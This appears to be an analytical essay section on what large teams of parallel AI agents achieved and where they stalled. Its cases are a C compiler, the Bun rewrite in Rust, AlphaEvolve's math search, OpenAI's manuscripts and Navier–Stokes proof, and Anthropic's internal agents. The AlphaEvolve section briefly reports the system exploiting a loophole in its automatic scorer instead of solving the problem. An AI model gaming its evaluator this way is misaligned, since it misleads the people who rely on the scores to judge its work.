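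Most of the records come from people with a stake in the result. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Sumner, who also works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate a large program into another language. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. The last two projects in the table are a set of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), and a proof about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI provided most of what outsiders know about both.

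| Project | Agents | Clock time | Cost | Human part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher wrote tests | Test programs, compiling Linux |
| Translation of Bun | About 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer ran the process | Bun's existing tests |
| AlphaEvolve | 2 to 20 parallel threads in one experiment | Varied | A few dollars for one easy problem | Mathematicians set up each problem | Automatic scores, some proofs |
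| 722 manuscripts | Mostly one per problem | Unknown | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Staff selected and organised the results | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | Perhaps $6.5 million | Staff steered the groups | Lean proof |

### A compiler and one giant task

Carlini asked 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the language C that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions a processor can run. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by saving a small file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same task, the system that stored the code made the second one choose again.

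At first, the work was easy to divide. Hundreds of tests were failing, and each agent picked a different one to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small program. Compiling the Linux kernel was much harder to divide because it was, in Carlini's words, "one giant task." All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so they got no further than one agent would have.

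Carlini solved this by dividing the task. He compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, an agent could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files, although some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler was used on two particular files together.

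This is a small example of what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", a method that lets more workers contribute at once. It came from one person's idea about testing, and extra agents would not have replaced that idea. It also depended on having a finished compiler to compare against, and researchers working on an unanswered question have no such reference.

The agents' compiler grew to 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux for three types of processor. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who has created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the programs the compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off, and it still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some machines.

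Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations and mostly failed, because new features kept breaking old ones. He had given earlier Claude models the same task. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. The skill of the individual model therefore seems to have limited the project at least as much as the number of copies did.

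### Translating half a million lines

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. It was 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and Sumner wanted to rewrite it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He estimated that the rewrite would take three engineers who knew the program well about a year.

Translating a program is unusually easy to divide among agents, because the old program already specifies what every part of the new one should do. Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes after the full run started, the agents began undoing each other's work with commands that affected the whole shared folder. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies, assigned 16 agents to each, and banned the commands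 that caused the trouble.

Only about a quarter of the agents were writing the first version of a change at any moment. For each writer, two agents looked for mistakes and one applied the corrections, so a group of 64 had 16 writers and 32 reviewers. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious errors that the Rust compiler had accepted. Identical models can therefore catch some of each other's mistakes if they get different information and instructions, though Sumner doesn't report how many they missed.

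The agents rewriting Bun in Rust produced up to 1,300 lines of code a minute, but the first full version didn't run. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing that version took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining eight or so days went into getting the program to start, pass its tests and work on every type of machine. Even if the agents had written the first version instantly, the project would have taken about nine days.

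Shared equipment also slowed the agents. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of space. More agents on the same machine would have made both problems worse.

Bun's tests contain more than a million checks, and the agents didn't delete or skip any tests. The translation still introduced 19 known errors, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in everyday use.

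If Sumner's estimate is right, the project was finished about 33 times faster than it would have been by a team of three. The speedup comes partly from having 64 copies and partly from each agent writing code much faster than a person. With the same 64 agents, it would probably have been much smaller on a program that nobody had written before.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve combines a language model with an automatic scorer. The model edits a collection of programs, the scorer runs each new program and rates the result, and the best programs start the next round. Most of these programs search for a mathematical object, such as a way to pack shapes as tightly as possible.

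The system matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, improved on it for several, and fell short on others. Because Georgiev and colleagues report the failures too, their study is better evidence of how the system performs across many problems than an account of one successful project would be.

Georgiev and colleagues also tested parallel work directly. On one problem, they ran AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, which shared their best results with each other. Runs with more threads beat the previous record sooner but needed more calls to the language model in total. Each call contributed less as the number of threads rose, as one would expect with a parallel penalty. The results were noisy, even when averaged over 10 to 100 runs for each setting.

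Runs that used only the most capable language model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model helped by proposing different approaches, even though its ideas were generally worse. This gives some support to Trammell's argument for mixing minds, though the results from mixed teams in the agent-scaling experiment did not clearly support it.

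People still had to prepare each problem, which usually took up to a few hours. At three hours each, 67 problems would need about 200 hours of expert time. People also had to design the scorer carefully, because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a loophole in it instead of solving the problem. Expert advice also made a large difference. When AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest set of points with a certain property, it did much worse than the best known answer until the mathematicians told it what size was possible. Then it found several sets of about that size.

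Georgiev and colleagues say they stopped where they did because of limits on human time and the length of their paper, not computing power. Emulations might avoid part of this constraint. AlphaEvolve needs a person to set up problems and write scorers, but copies of an expert mathematician could do both themselves.

### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 families of related results, which the company selected after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This is very close to the original claim's arrangement, in which each copy works alone on its own problem.

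The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the statement about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to the usual procedure: a result related to the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

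The 372 families equal about 9% of the number of problems tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes them as the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems too. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If each of the 4,000 attempts took as much, the total would be about 32 hours per published family. OpenAI hasn't said how much computing the unsuccessful attempts used.

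Checking has gone much more slowly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, so papers that seem separate can share a mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some because of faulty proofs.

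Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same figure in late November. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof, or 4% of the roughly 4,000 problems. Nobody has published a count of how many results independent mathematicians have confirmed. Epoch AI has accepted some as solutions to problems on its Erdős list. Sutherland, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

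Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he read cited other researchers better. If an expert needed a 40-hour week for each family, checking all 372 would take more than seven years. Volunteers could share the work, since the families are mostly separate, but each subject has a limited number of experts.

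It is also uncertain whether many copies would have enough problems to work on. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own questions, because these were so specialised that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, copies could keep working after a list of known problems ran out, but they might drift toward questions that few people need answered.

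A better model also contributed to the manuscripts. OpenAI describes its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which solved few of Epoch AI's Erdős problems.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had done the opposite and put a large group of agents on a single problem. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids move. The agents were trying to determine whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. After 88 hours, they had a proof that it can, given a smooth outside force.

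The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second and sent about three messages an hour. One agent writing at that speed would need about 100 years to produce as much text. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from OpenAI's entire effort, across several problems, would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

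Most of that text may have been unnecessary. Separate groups tried to prove opposite answers, so at least some were bound to fail. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, and OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the groups working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also moved agents from other problems and used an AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. A very large group can therefore work on one proof, but nobody has tried the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents to find out whether the group had to be so large.

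The proof also passed a check in Lean, which Quanta Magazine says gave mathematicians confidence in it. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the written one, so the computer did not check the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof on another famous problem, in particle physics, but five physicists want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

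### From more code to more finished software

Reviewing is also slow in ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague normally reads before they go in. If reviewers spend the same total time as before, each change gets less than half as much attention. Otherwise, the changes have to wait, or reviewers have less time to write their own code.

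In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases, the program versions developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law can give such a result. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and the other steps take as long as before, total output rises by 30% when coding originally took about 36% of the time. The other steps might include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range and the 180% and 30% figures may not describe the same developers.

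A release can also contain more improvements than before, so counting releases could understate the gain. Downloads did not rise, which makes a very large hidden gain less likely, although people may not have time to try more software. Some of the extra code may also have little value.

These findings concern people who use AI tools, and some of the bottlenecks would disappear with emulations. Copies of a skilled programmer could write and review code, talk to users and plan the next version, dividing their time between these jobs as needed, like the agents that reviewed each other's work on Bun. Running more copies would not increase the number of customers who want new software.

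### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

AI research might be a better place to look for a large gain, because the agents work for a company that wants faster progress and controls most of the process. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on one of its internal platforms. It also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

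In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller gain is still possible, but the finding suggests that the number of running agents is a poor guide to how much research gets done.

Part of the explanation may be that 26% is a modest share. If people did as much work as before and all of Claude's work were additional, total work would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times its earlier level. That would speed up progress by only about 16% with λ = 0.5, and by 35% with no parallel penalty. The true increase in work is probably larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead. But doubling the speed of progress would require four times as much work with λ = 0.5 and 16 times as much with λ = 0.25.

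Most of the 30,000 agents therefore probably do much less than a researcher would. Some may handle small jobs or check other agents' work, as half of them did on Bun. Others may be waiting for an experiment, and the computing power for experiments is one of the fixed inputs that more thinking can't replace. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run may take weeks.

Claude's share was below 1% in February, so a change in pace had only about six months to appear, and a research project can take longer than that to improve a finished model. Progress may also have become harder as the models improved, which would hide some of the gain from the extra work. Anthropic's figures don't separate these causes, but the modest share alone could explain why the pace had not doubled.

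If human work stays constant, the same calculation shows the pace doubling when Claude leads 75% of the work with λ = 0.5, or 94% with λ = 0.25. If Claude's share rises that far and the pace still doesn't double, a low share will no longer be enough to explain why.
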